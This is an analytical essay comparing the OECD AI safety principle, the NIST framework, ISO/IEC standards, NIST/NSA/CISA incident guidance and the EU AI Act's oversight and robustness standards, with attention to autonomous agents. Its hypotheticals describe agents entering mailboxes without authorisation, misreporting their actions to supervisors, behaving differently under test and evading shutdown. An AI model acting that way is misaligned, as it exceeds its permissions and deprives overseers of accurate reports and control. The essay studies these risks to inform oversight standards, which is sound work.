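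"Function appropriately" is ambiguous too. An engineer would most naturally take it to mean that the system does its job, as when a speech recogniser transcribes correctly. By that standard the agent was working well, because it found a quick way to learn who approves exceptions, but it failed if "appropriately" also means staying within limits people would want.

The OECD report gives some idea of which reading governments had in mind. Its examples of governments applying the principle include Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions by federal institutions, a Turkish plan for a national data inventory, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. These mostly concern systems with a known purpose. But they are weak evidence of how governments would treat agents, because few people were using agents when the governments acted.

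The call for systematic risk management doesn't require anyone to quantify risk. But risk managers usually think of risk as likelihood combined with severity, and calling a risk "unreasonable" means comparing it with some limit. A firm that cannot estimate likelihood can still write a risk-management plan, but it will struggle to tell whether the plan is good enough.

### The NIST framework

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI in any sector. It divides the work into four functions. An organisation is supposed to *govern* by setting policies and assigning responsibilities, *map* the setting a system will operate in and what could go wrong there, *measure* the risks, and *manage* them by deciding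 what to do about each. The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site.

Much of the framework's vocabulary comes from the OECD. Besides the definition of an AI system, NIST took the term "AI actors", for those who build or run a system, and a diagram of the AI lifecycle, and it credits the OECD for both. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For this definition it instead cites ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from 2018, and a 2016 circular from the White House budget office.

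Both sources are older than the OECD principles, so the assumption that people can estimate risk would very probably have entered the NIST framework without those principles. One can't quite rule out an indirect effect, since Congress asked for the framework in the same Act that copied the OECD's definition. But NIST had already spent years writing risk-management frameworks for computer security, so it was unlikely to do something very different for AI.

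NIST is more cautious about estimates than its definition suggests. It acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, that people can oversimplify or game existing measures, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. It also warns against treating a risk as low because nobody can measure it. NIST accepts that a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out how to specify risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. That could easily be the case for an agent that might escape its developer's control.

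The NIST framework also moves away from the assumption that people can foresee every use. It is designed to address new risks as they emerge, and it recommends tracking risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. A subcategory under "manage" calls for mechanisms, with people responsible for them, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The agent in the mailbox would be covered even though nothing had broken. "Intended use" is vague for a general-purpose model, but the framework is evidently not limited to the narrower reading of the OECD clause, even though it borrows the OECD's terms.

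The NIST framework sets no limit on how much risk an AI system may carry. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow any limits already set by law or their industry, and otherwise define reasonable ones themselves. One subcategory calls for them to show that a system's remaining risk is within their tolerance, so an organisation following the framework has to meet a limit, but usually one it set itself.

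### The ISO standards on risk and management

ISO and the IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. Two of its standards cover largely the same topics as the NIST framework.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk. It applies the general process in ISO 31000: an organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses risks, compares them with the criteria, treats them where needed, and keeps monitoring and recording. The additions for AI include a list of possible sources of risk, such as complex environments, lack of explainability and the level of automation. The organisation should therefore consider autonomy, but the standard has no test for it. Firms cannot be certified against the standard because it contains only recommendations.

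ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a firm's AI management system, which is a set of policies and routines, not software. To be certified, the firm must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its risks, assess how its systems affect people and society, audit itself, and have its senior managers review the results. An annex lists several dozen controls, and the firm must justify leaving any of them out. An outside auditor checks whether the firm has met these requirements but does not test the AI.

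The phrase "foreseeable misuse" also appears in ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment to consider the consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. Guide 51 had already established the phrase within ISO, so a source common to both the standard and the OECD principle is at least as likely as borrowing from the OECD. The standard is a little looser about estimation, requiring firms to assess the likelihood of each risk only where applicable. This leaves them a way to deal with risks they cannot quantify.

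| Text | Status | What an organisation does | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD safety principle, 2019 | Non-binding recommendation | Keeps systems safe in use, keeps records, manages risk | Not specified |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | Voluntary framework | Governs, maps, measures and manages risks | The organisation, unless a law or industry rule applies |
| ISO/IEC 23894, February 2023 | Guidance, no certificate | Runs the ISO 31000 process with AI's particular risks in mind | The organisation |
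| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification | Runs a management system with risk and impact assessments | The organisation, within its legal duties |

In Schiff's terms these are process standards. A firm could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without knowing how often its agent gets into mailboxes, so a certificate is poor evidence about any particular agent. The process approach is attractive for a standard that has to serve hospitals, banks and game studios, since no single failure rate would suit all of them. ISO takes the same approach to quality and information security.

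### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Suppose that a firm with such a certificate sells the travel-cost agent. It gives the agent 1,000 test tasks and counts a failure whenever the agent opens an account that nobody authorised it to use. There are no failures. If p is the true chance of a failure in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

The firm wants to know how large p could be without making this record very surprising. By the usual convention, it looks for the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

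(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound.

If the firm's customers run the agent a million times a day, a rate of 0.3% means about 3,000 unauthorised entries daily. The true figure may be much lower, and could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. To lower that bound to one entry a day, the firm would need about 3 million clean runs. That might be feasible for a chatbot's short answers, but it would be expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task.

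The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when it comes across a password left in a shared file, which happens in one real task out of 10,000. Even if the firm draws its 1,000 test tasks at random from real ones, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains a password. In service there would be about 100 such cases a day. If the testers invent the tasks and never think of stray passwords, running more tests will not reveal the problem.

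Testers can get around this by deliberately leaving passwords for the agent to find. This is a better test of whether the agent would use one, but the result no longer estimates how often that will happen, because passwords are much more common in the tests than in real life. Both methods also become unreliable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The calculation counts every unauthorised entry equally, whether the agent reads one email or empties a bank account, so the firm would need a separate estimate of severity to calculate risk in NIST's sense.

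*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes the same difficulty for governments. There is little historical evidence about many emerging AI risks, models change quickly, and their behaviour in evaluations does not always predict what they do after release. The paper presents a proposal, from a guide by three researchers, that governments rely less on predicting probabilities and impacts and put more effort into reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. This seems right for risks that nobody can quantify, but a government with a limited budget would still need a rough idea of which harms are more likely, or it would have to prepare equally for all of them.

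### The 2024 report and the revision it led to

An override mechanism fits this approach because it can be worth having even when nobody knows how often people will need it. The OECD added one to its safety principle in 2024. The committee responsible for the recommendation sent the Council a report, dated 24 April, that assessed the text and proposed changes, and ministers adopted the revision on 3 May. The revision changed what adherents had committed to, but only the report explains the reasons in any detail.

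In paragraph 51 of its report, the OECD committee referred to discussions about the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a key topic at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It therefore suggested that the safety principle could mention mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. This is direct evidence that a set of principles could be adapted to address a concern about the most capable AI.

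The adopted clause follows the proposal closely, but the OECD added "as appropriate", which makes it easier for an adherent to decide that a particular system needs no such mechanism. The recommendation mentions neither loss of control nor the summit. The OECD's summary of the changes refers to override "by human interaction", but the clause omits this phrase, so an automatic cut-off would apparently satisfy the clause.

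Still, the new clause makes one important improvement on the 2019 wording. It covers "undesired behaviour" even if that behaviour is not a malfunction and could not have been foreseen, so it applies to the agent in the mailbox without any argument about what "appropriately" means. The clause is less helpful if nobody notices the behaviour, or if the agent has found a way to keep running after its operator switches it off.

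The OECD also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because its committee had concluded that they apply to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life. If a standards committee had divided up its work according to the 2019 headings, as in the earlier worry, it would have treated risk management as a branch of robustness, a classification the OECD itself later corrected. NIST had avoided this problem by making risk management the framework as a whole and treating safety as one of several characteristics of a trustworthy system.

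*Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI website about the revision, says the principles address "tangible AI risks" in areas like cybersecurity, misuse and privacy, "rather than hypothetical scenarios". This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 51, since loss of control was about as hypothetical as any risk governments were discussing in 2023. The article expresses its authors' own views, and they may have been thinking mainly of the changes on misinformation. Still, a standards drafter who read the article and the final clause but not the report could reasonably conclude that the clause was about faulty products.

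### What governments found difficult

In December 2023 the OECD sent governments a questionnaire for the report. Most of those that replied were positive about the principles. Some reported difficulties, mainly in turning the principles into practical measures, because they are so general and wide-ranging. Several governments wanted the OECD to help translate the principles into technical standards and certification. Others suggested examining how well they apply to frontier models, the most capable ones. One government thought these models' risks would require additional standards and assurance methods.

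These answers don't fit either hypothesis about early principles well. If vague wording had made later rules much easier to write, the people writing them would probably not have named vagueness as their main problem. But they mostly wanted more detail, and they did not complain that the wording contained the wrong assumptions or stopped them from covering a risk.

The questionnaire provides limited evidence. According to the report, "most Adherents" see cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but only seven respondents answered that question, out of 46 adherents at the time. Seventeen answered the question about opportunities. The report's other evidence of progress is a database of about 850 policy initiatives from adherents and the EU, but counting initiatives does little to show whether any of them made a system safer.

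### Whether the override clause reached a standard

There is no good evidence that the OECD's May 2024 clause has influenced technical standards. The NIST framework and both ISO standards came out earlier, so none of them could have borrowed it. The NIST framework's provision on deactivating systems is quite similar to the OECD clause and predates it by more than a year. The OECD may have borrowed from NIST, but the similarity alone doesn't establish that. NIST did influence the OECD on another point. The OECD report cites NIST's use of a simpler description of the AI lifecycle when proposing that the OECD simplify its own.

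The closest match in later American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST's older documents use "AI". The agencies set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Under these practices, organisations should give each agent only the access it needs, build ways to block, contain or terminate its activity quickly, and monitor the channels through which it could copy its own model. One practice is to "mitigate and shut down undesired activity".

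That is close to the OECD's "undesired behaviour", but NIST, NSA and CISA name existing cybersecurity guidance as their starting point and cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for many of the individual measures. Network defenders have long planned for cutting off intruders, so they would not have needed the OECD to suggest cutting off an agent. The practices are also government guidance, not a standard from a standards body.

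Their definition of an incident departs further from the 2019 clause. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed to limit its task or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit. An incident does not count if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the attacker instructed the action. The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target.

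By this definition, the agent in the mailbox has caused a control incident even if it cut travel costs by a third and every component worked perfectly. The agencies therefore no longer equate failure with malfunction. They have also partly given up on foreseeing particular uses, since they advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, whatever the task. But they have not solved the problem of estimation. They say each organisation should set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and they leave further work on severity scoring for the future.

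### Other work on agents and evaluation since 2025

NIST made a similar change of vocabulary in its wider incident work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Unintended actions are roughly what the 2019 clause lacked, and NIST could add them without changing anything it had taken from the OECD. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

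Much of NIST's other work on agents concerns security. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for different kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control their permissions. Such controls could have kept the travel-cost agent out of the mailbox. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft terminology of attacks on AI systems, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST intends the terms to inform other standards, so wording chosen now could persist. However, the draft is about people attacking agents, which is a different problem from an agent exceeding its instructions unprompted.

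Two other projects concern evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on the test questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft with a comment period ending on 22 February 2027. "Uplift" usually means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as a novice's ability to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators often measure it by comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't. This goes well beyond the general advice in the 2023 framework, but it still concerns misuse by people, the part of the problem already named in the 2019 clause.

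The framework is also under revision. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A year earlier, the OECD had added misinformation and environmental sustainability to its principles. The wish to stay aligned with the OECD influenced the definition of an AI system, but it did not stop the White House from ordering changes for political reasons. If the framework still deals poorly with agents after the revision, it will be difficult to blame wording that NIST was free to change.

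The ISO/IEC committee has mostly extended the management approach. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006, requirements for the bodies that audit firms against ISO/IEC 42001. These should make certificates more consistent, but they add no limit on how often a system may fail. The committee has also begun work on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is closer to the testing an agent needs, because it is more like leaving passwords for the agent to find than drawing tasks at random.

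Deception is harder to classify under any of these documents. Suppose the agent tells the manager that it found the approver's name in the staff directory, when it had found it by reading the finance director's email. Under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, entering the mailbox is a control incident. The false report counts as a control incident only if it compromises one of the operator's policies or measures, and a firm might never have thought to write down that its software should report its own actions truthfully. The firm could argue that such a policy was implicit. It could also write the policy down and test for it, and nothing in the OECD clause, the NIST framework or the ISO standards prevents this.

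## The EU's ethics guidelines, the AI Act and its unfinished standards

The NIST framework and the ISO standards are voluntary. In the European Union, principles from the same years have become binding duties, and CEN and CENELEC are still writing the accompanying standards.

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements and a trial checklist, in April 2019 and a revised checklist for developers in July 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It stated in the explanatory memorandum that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final Act cites the guidelines in a recital and encourages standards bodies to take them into account.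 The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), an early version of its instructions to CEN and CENELEC, also refers to the expert group.

### Seven requirements and seven articles

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the requirements for high-risk systems. These seven articles don't match the expert group's seven requirements one to one. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, call the Act's duties "closely aligned" with the group's requirements. That description is fair for the headings but less so for the text under them.

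| 2019 requirement | Closest articles | Left out or narrowed in those articles | Topics of the requested standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Helping people make their own informed choices | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Reproducibility | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Privacy, mostly a matter for EU data-protection law | Data governance and quality |
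| Transparency | 12, 13 | Explanations for the people a system affects | Record keeping, transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Involving affected groups in the design | Data governance and quality |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | All of it | None |
| Accountability | 11, 12 | Redress for people harmed | Record keeping, quality management, conformity assessment |

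The last column uses the ten topics that the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, as listed by the policy magazine The European Files. Technical documentation (Article 11) is not among them, perhaps because an annex to the Act already sets out what the documentation must contain.

The biggest change was in scope. The expert group addressed anyone who develops or uses AI, but Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their intended purpose. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The travel-cost agent from the earlier example would fall outside these articles, even if it opened many mailboxes, because finding cheaper flights is not a high-risk purpose.

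The intended reader also changed. The guidelines called for explanations to the people affected by a decision, whereas Article 13 requires the provider, the firm that puts a system on the market, to inform the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Other parts of the Act restore some of what was lost. For example, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision, and firms may adopt voluntary codes on environmental sustainability and inclusive design.

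The 2020 checklist turned the requirements into questions for developers to ask themselves, including whether a system might create attachment, stimulate addictive behaviour or manipulate its users. The Act bans some manipulative systems and has separate disclosure duties, but Articles 9 to 15 don't mention manipulation by the system itself. A provider might still have to consider manipulation under Article 9 as a foreseeable risk to health or rights.

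In 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the Act's scope again. AI can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product. The new definition covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A recital excludes systems meant only for convenience or automation from the first group. An agent built into a product for convenience alone would therefore qualify only if its failure or malfunction endangered people or property, but it could cause harm without any part failing.

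A heading dropped from the law can return in standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, from Luxembourg's standards body (July 2026), lists the projects of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. One is a draft on evaluating the environmental impact of AI systems, which none of the ten topics covers. The Act itself later called for standards on energy use, so the committee wasn't acting only on its own initiative, but the ten topics evidently did not limit what it could work on.

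JTC 21's division of work is a test of the earlier worry that separate headings would leave gaps between working groups. The committee at first planned to treat several requirements together in a "trustworthiness framework". *prSRPS EN 18229*, an entry by the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes a first part on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed transparency and oversight together as a separate part, and by August each had its own, with two more for accuracy and robustness. An agent that hides its steps from a supervisor falls under at least three of the five parts. But the same working group is responsible for the parts on transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness, which makes it less likely that each set of drafters will leave the problem to another. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's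 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), JTC 21 is also preparing a report on how its standards fit together.

### Human oversight in the guidelines and the Act

The 2019 guidelines described three kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" can intervene in the design and monitors the system while it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. The experts remarked that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it.

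Article 14 drops the three labels. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when something is wrong
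- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

The stop button appeared in both the 2019 trial checklist and the 2020 version. The phrase alone would be weak evidence that the Commission borrowed it, because factory machines have long had emergency stops, but it is fairly good evidence when combined with the Commission's statement about where its requirements came from.

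Article 14 omits the experts' remark about testing and instead requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. If people cannot watch a very autonomous system closely, the 2019 rule makes up for this with testing. Article 14 calls for oversight to match the system's autonomy, which may be hardest to achieve when autonomy is high. A provider could still reach the experts' conclusion through Article 9, which requires it to test the system and reduce the risks it finds, but nothing in Article 14 directs it to that conclusion.

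### What a provider would have to show

A provider can demonstrate compliance in its own way, but a harmonised standard makes this much easier. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a standard gains its legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, so it no longer has to defend its own method in detail. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance.

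The draft for Article 14 is the third part of the trustworthiness framework. DIN, the German standards body, sells it from about €105 and publishes the contents list, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for free. The headings follow Article 14 closely. They list four functions taken almost word for word from the article ("disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition"), and other sections cover automation bias and the interpretation of outputs.

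To judge from the headings, a provider would start by identifying scenarios in which something could go wrong and working out how quickly a person would have to react. It would then choose from three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review, in which people examine what the system has already done
- alert-triggered intervention, in which the system calls on a person when something looks wrong
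- continuous monitoring, in which a person watches while the system works

The provider would record its choices, specify any measures it leaves to the deployer, and explain them in the instructions for use and the technical documentation. One heading covers how much risk may remain when the deployer is responsible for a measure. Another covers testing for automation bias, which would require evidence about people as well as software. For example, a provider could plant mistakes in the output and count how many the reviewers catch.

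The draft also has a section on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Its drafters therefore expected some high-risk systems to act too quickly for anyone to step in.

### A hiring agent with 400 steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The agent reads the applications, looks up previous employers, scores the candidates, and sends out rejections. It takes 400 steps at two steps a second, so it finishes in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If a supervisor needs 15 seconds to read and judge each step, checking all of them takes 100 minutes. Strict continuous monitoring would therefore make the agent 30 times slower.

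A stop button has a related problem. If the agent takes r steps a second and the supervisor needs t seconds to notice an alert, understand it and press the button, the number of further steps is

n = r × t.

If an agent takes two steps a second and its supervisor takes 20 seconds to react, the agent takes 40 more steps before the supervisor reacts (n = 40). Those steps may all be harmless searches, or they may include emails rejecting job applicants. To limit the agent to one further step, the supervisor would have to react within half a second.

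Understanding is harder to put into numbers. A supervisor can know in general what the agent is good at but not why it ranked one candidate below another after dozens of searches. The agent may give a short explanation, but somebody would have to check that too.

But Article 14 prescribes results and leaves the methods open. Bisconti and Galisai describe the Act's duties in general as "outcomes and processes rather than design recipes". Article 14 does not require a person to approve every step, so the provider could let the agent search and score freely but make it wait for review before it sends anything. If five of the 400 steps send batches of rejections and a supervisor takes four minutes to review each batch, the total is 20 minutes, and someone has looked at every rejection before it goes out. The legislators chose to fix a method only for remote biometric identification, where two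 people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

This reply is mostly right. An agent can still meet Article 14 even if its supervisor cannot follow 400 steps in real time, and the draft's section on infeasible intervention suggests that the drafters read the article the same way. But the approval step works only if the provider has correctly identified which steps matter. If the supervisor approves only the agent's emails, the agent could still reject a candidate by changing their status in the company's database, and another program might then send the rejection automatically.

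Approval also depends on accurate information. If the agent writes that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience but actually penalised a gap in employment, the supervisor could approve the batch based on a false reason. A separate record of what the agent did would help. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require tamper-resistant logs for safety-relevant functions. For systems that act through tools, the logs would include each tool call, its parameters and its result. A reviewer could then see that the agent had looked up employment gaps, though not necessarily how much weight it gave them.

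Article 14 does not mention systems that mislead their supervisors, but a test for this could reasonably come under the duty to let people detect anomalies. Like other harmonised standards, the draft has an annex linking its content to provisions of the Act, and Bisconti and Galisai note that consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise such annexes. A committee therefore has a reason to stay close to the legal wording, since a clause that matches no provision adds nothing to the presumption of conformity. Inherited wording can influence a standard this way as well as through its headings, and the mechanism is more specific. But because a test for concealment could fit under the duty on anomalies, Article 14 will be only a small part of the reason if the final standard lacks one.

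### What "Lost in Vagueness" finds missing

Article 15 gives providers even less guidance on robustness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of its performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. An assessor must specify both, in that order, before a test and a pass mark make sense.

Even the right measure of performance depends on the use. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks many acceptable ones. A shop might accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector that catches nearly every thief. Accuracy alone does not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

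Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies to show that even similar systems can need different tests. Both studies used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and exposed the system to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it could still recognise signs of tuberculosis in American images. A system could pass either test and fail the other. Tamponi and colleagues attribute such differences to the use case, the data and the model.

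They find that the standards available or planned in late 2025 did not give providers enough help with these choices. Europe had adopted only the first part of the ISO series on neural networks, the overview of methods. Most other kinds of AI, including generative systems, had little or no coverage. The Act also does not settle what makes a benchmark suitable or who should maintain it.

Official expectations were also hard to reconcile. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of standards that would cover all sectors but also be prescriptive and clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination "hardly feasible". In its formal request, the Commission was more practical, asking that any standard unable to cover every purpose at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing between them. Tamponi and colleagues judge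 that neither the existing standards nor the planned ones met that request.

The ISO draft with the German speech recogniser appeared a month after the paper and partly addresses its criticism. However, the draft still covers only neural networks and sets no pass mark.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a framework with several layers:

- general standards that set out shared terms and principles
- standards for particular fields, with a list of the disturbances that matter at each stage of a system's life
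- a regularly updated repository of recommended tests and measures, to which providers could add methods and report their experience
- benchmarks, and supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, matched to particular uses

Bisconti and Galisai independently favour a similar division in which general standards define families of tests and sector profiles set the thresholds. The case for layers is strong because no single threshold suits every use. However, layered standards would take time, and the general standard has to come first. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards for firms that must comply with both the Act and EU product laws, but those standards are expected to build on the general ones the Commission has already cited.

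The repository is the most original part of the proposal, and it might keep methods current when standards cannot. But its legal value would be limited. Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would be "only informative", so a firm that adopted a better test from the repository would gain no presumption of conformity from it. Someone would also have to check the contributions, since providers have an interest in recommending tests their own products pass.

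Their two-part question about robustness could also be useful for detecting deception, which they don't discuss. A tester could treat signs that a test is under way as one of the disturbances. The hiring agent would handle the same applications twice, once with obviously invented names and once with realistic ones, and the tester would compare its behaviour. A large difference would be a failure of robustness, even if the agent scored excellently throughout the obvious test. The method would miss an agent that recognised both versions as tests, but it suggests that a committee could interpret "robustness" to cover more than noise and dialects.

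### The drafts in late 2026

The standards were originally due by 30 April 2025, but the first one came more than a year later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management systems, the internal policies and procedures a provider needs to comply with the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, once the Commission had cited it.

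The first finished standard covers quality management, the subject of Article 17, and none of the requirements that come most directly from the 2019 guidelines. The standards for those requirements were still drafts. Three, all from CEN, were already in public enquiry, when national standards bodies and others comment: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity.

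| Subject | Article | Position in the second half of 2026 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Draft went to enquiry in May | CEN |
| Datasets, and bias | 10 | Two standards in development in July | Portail Qualité |
| Logging | 12 | Draft went to enquiry on 28 May | CEN |
| Transparency | 13 | Draft edition due in January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight | 14 | German enquiry closed on 7 October | DIN |
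| Accuracy | 15 | German project opened on 4 August | DIN |
| Robustness | 15 | German project opened on 4 August | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft went to enquiry on 7 May | CEN |
| Quality management | 17 | Published in July, in force from October | Digital Policy Alert |

According to CEN's records, the logging draft should have gone to enquiry in February 2025 and was 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late. Accuracy and robustness are the furthest behind, although the committee had earlier work to build on when it started on them in August. StandICT.eu's earlier call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, sought contributions on both subjects while they were still part of the combined framework.

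### How far missing standards explain the postponement

Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. In the recitals, the legislators explain the postponement by citing late standards, the late appointment of national authorities, and delays in setting up the bodies that assess conformity.

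The unfinished standards were a large part of the problem. On the original date, providers would have had one published standard, three weeks old and not yet cited in the Official Journal, and nothing that gave a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. Each firm would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness or "effective" oversight meant, and defend its decision to an authority that some countries had not yet set up.

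But harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act could legally have applied without them. It also allows the Commission to set its own technical requirements, called common specifications, when suitable standards are missing. The recitals of the Omnibus list the lack of these specifications and of alternative guidance among the reasons for delay, so the Commission could have filled part of the gap itself. Late standards also can't explain the rest of the Omnibus, which reduces paperwork for smaller firms, weakens the duty to train staff in AI, and moves machinery to a separate regime. Those changes came from a broader campaign to simplify EU rules. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only bought itself time.

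The postponement probably would not have been this long if the standards had been ready, because 16 extra months would have been hard to justify, but the missing standards do not fully explain it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties would start once it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than set dates. The legislators kept the dates and dropped the condition, so the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are finished.

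It is harder to say how much the early wording contributed to the delay. Ten broad topics left JTC 21 with much to decide, but Bisconti and Galisai describe difficulties that sharper wording would not have removed. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, models can often score well on benchmarks through superficial pattern-matching, and providers frequently update their models after release. The guidelines had included reproducibility, which Article 15 omits. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining it as the stability of measured properties across runs, since identical outputs are too much to expect. If legislators had put a numerical robustness threshold in the Act in 2021, they would have had to choose it before most of these problems had a good answer.

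The legislators could have used the Omnibus to revise Article 14 for agents, but none of its 47 recitals mentions agents or human oversight. They did add a detailed ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, with examples of safeguards a provider might use, so they could evidently address the behaviour of a particular kind of AI when they saw an urgent need. Their silence on agents suggests a lack of demand more than an inability to change the text, especially since the Omnibus was meant to lighten the law.

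The quality-management standard took about a year to get from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the drafts on risk management, logging, oversight and cybersecurity could be ready before December 2027, and the transparency draft would probably be slightly late. The drafts on accuracy and robustness would need to move faster than that to be ready in time.

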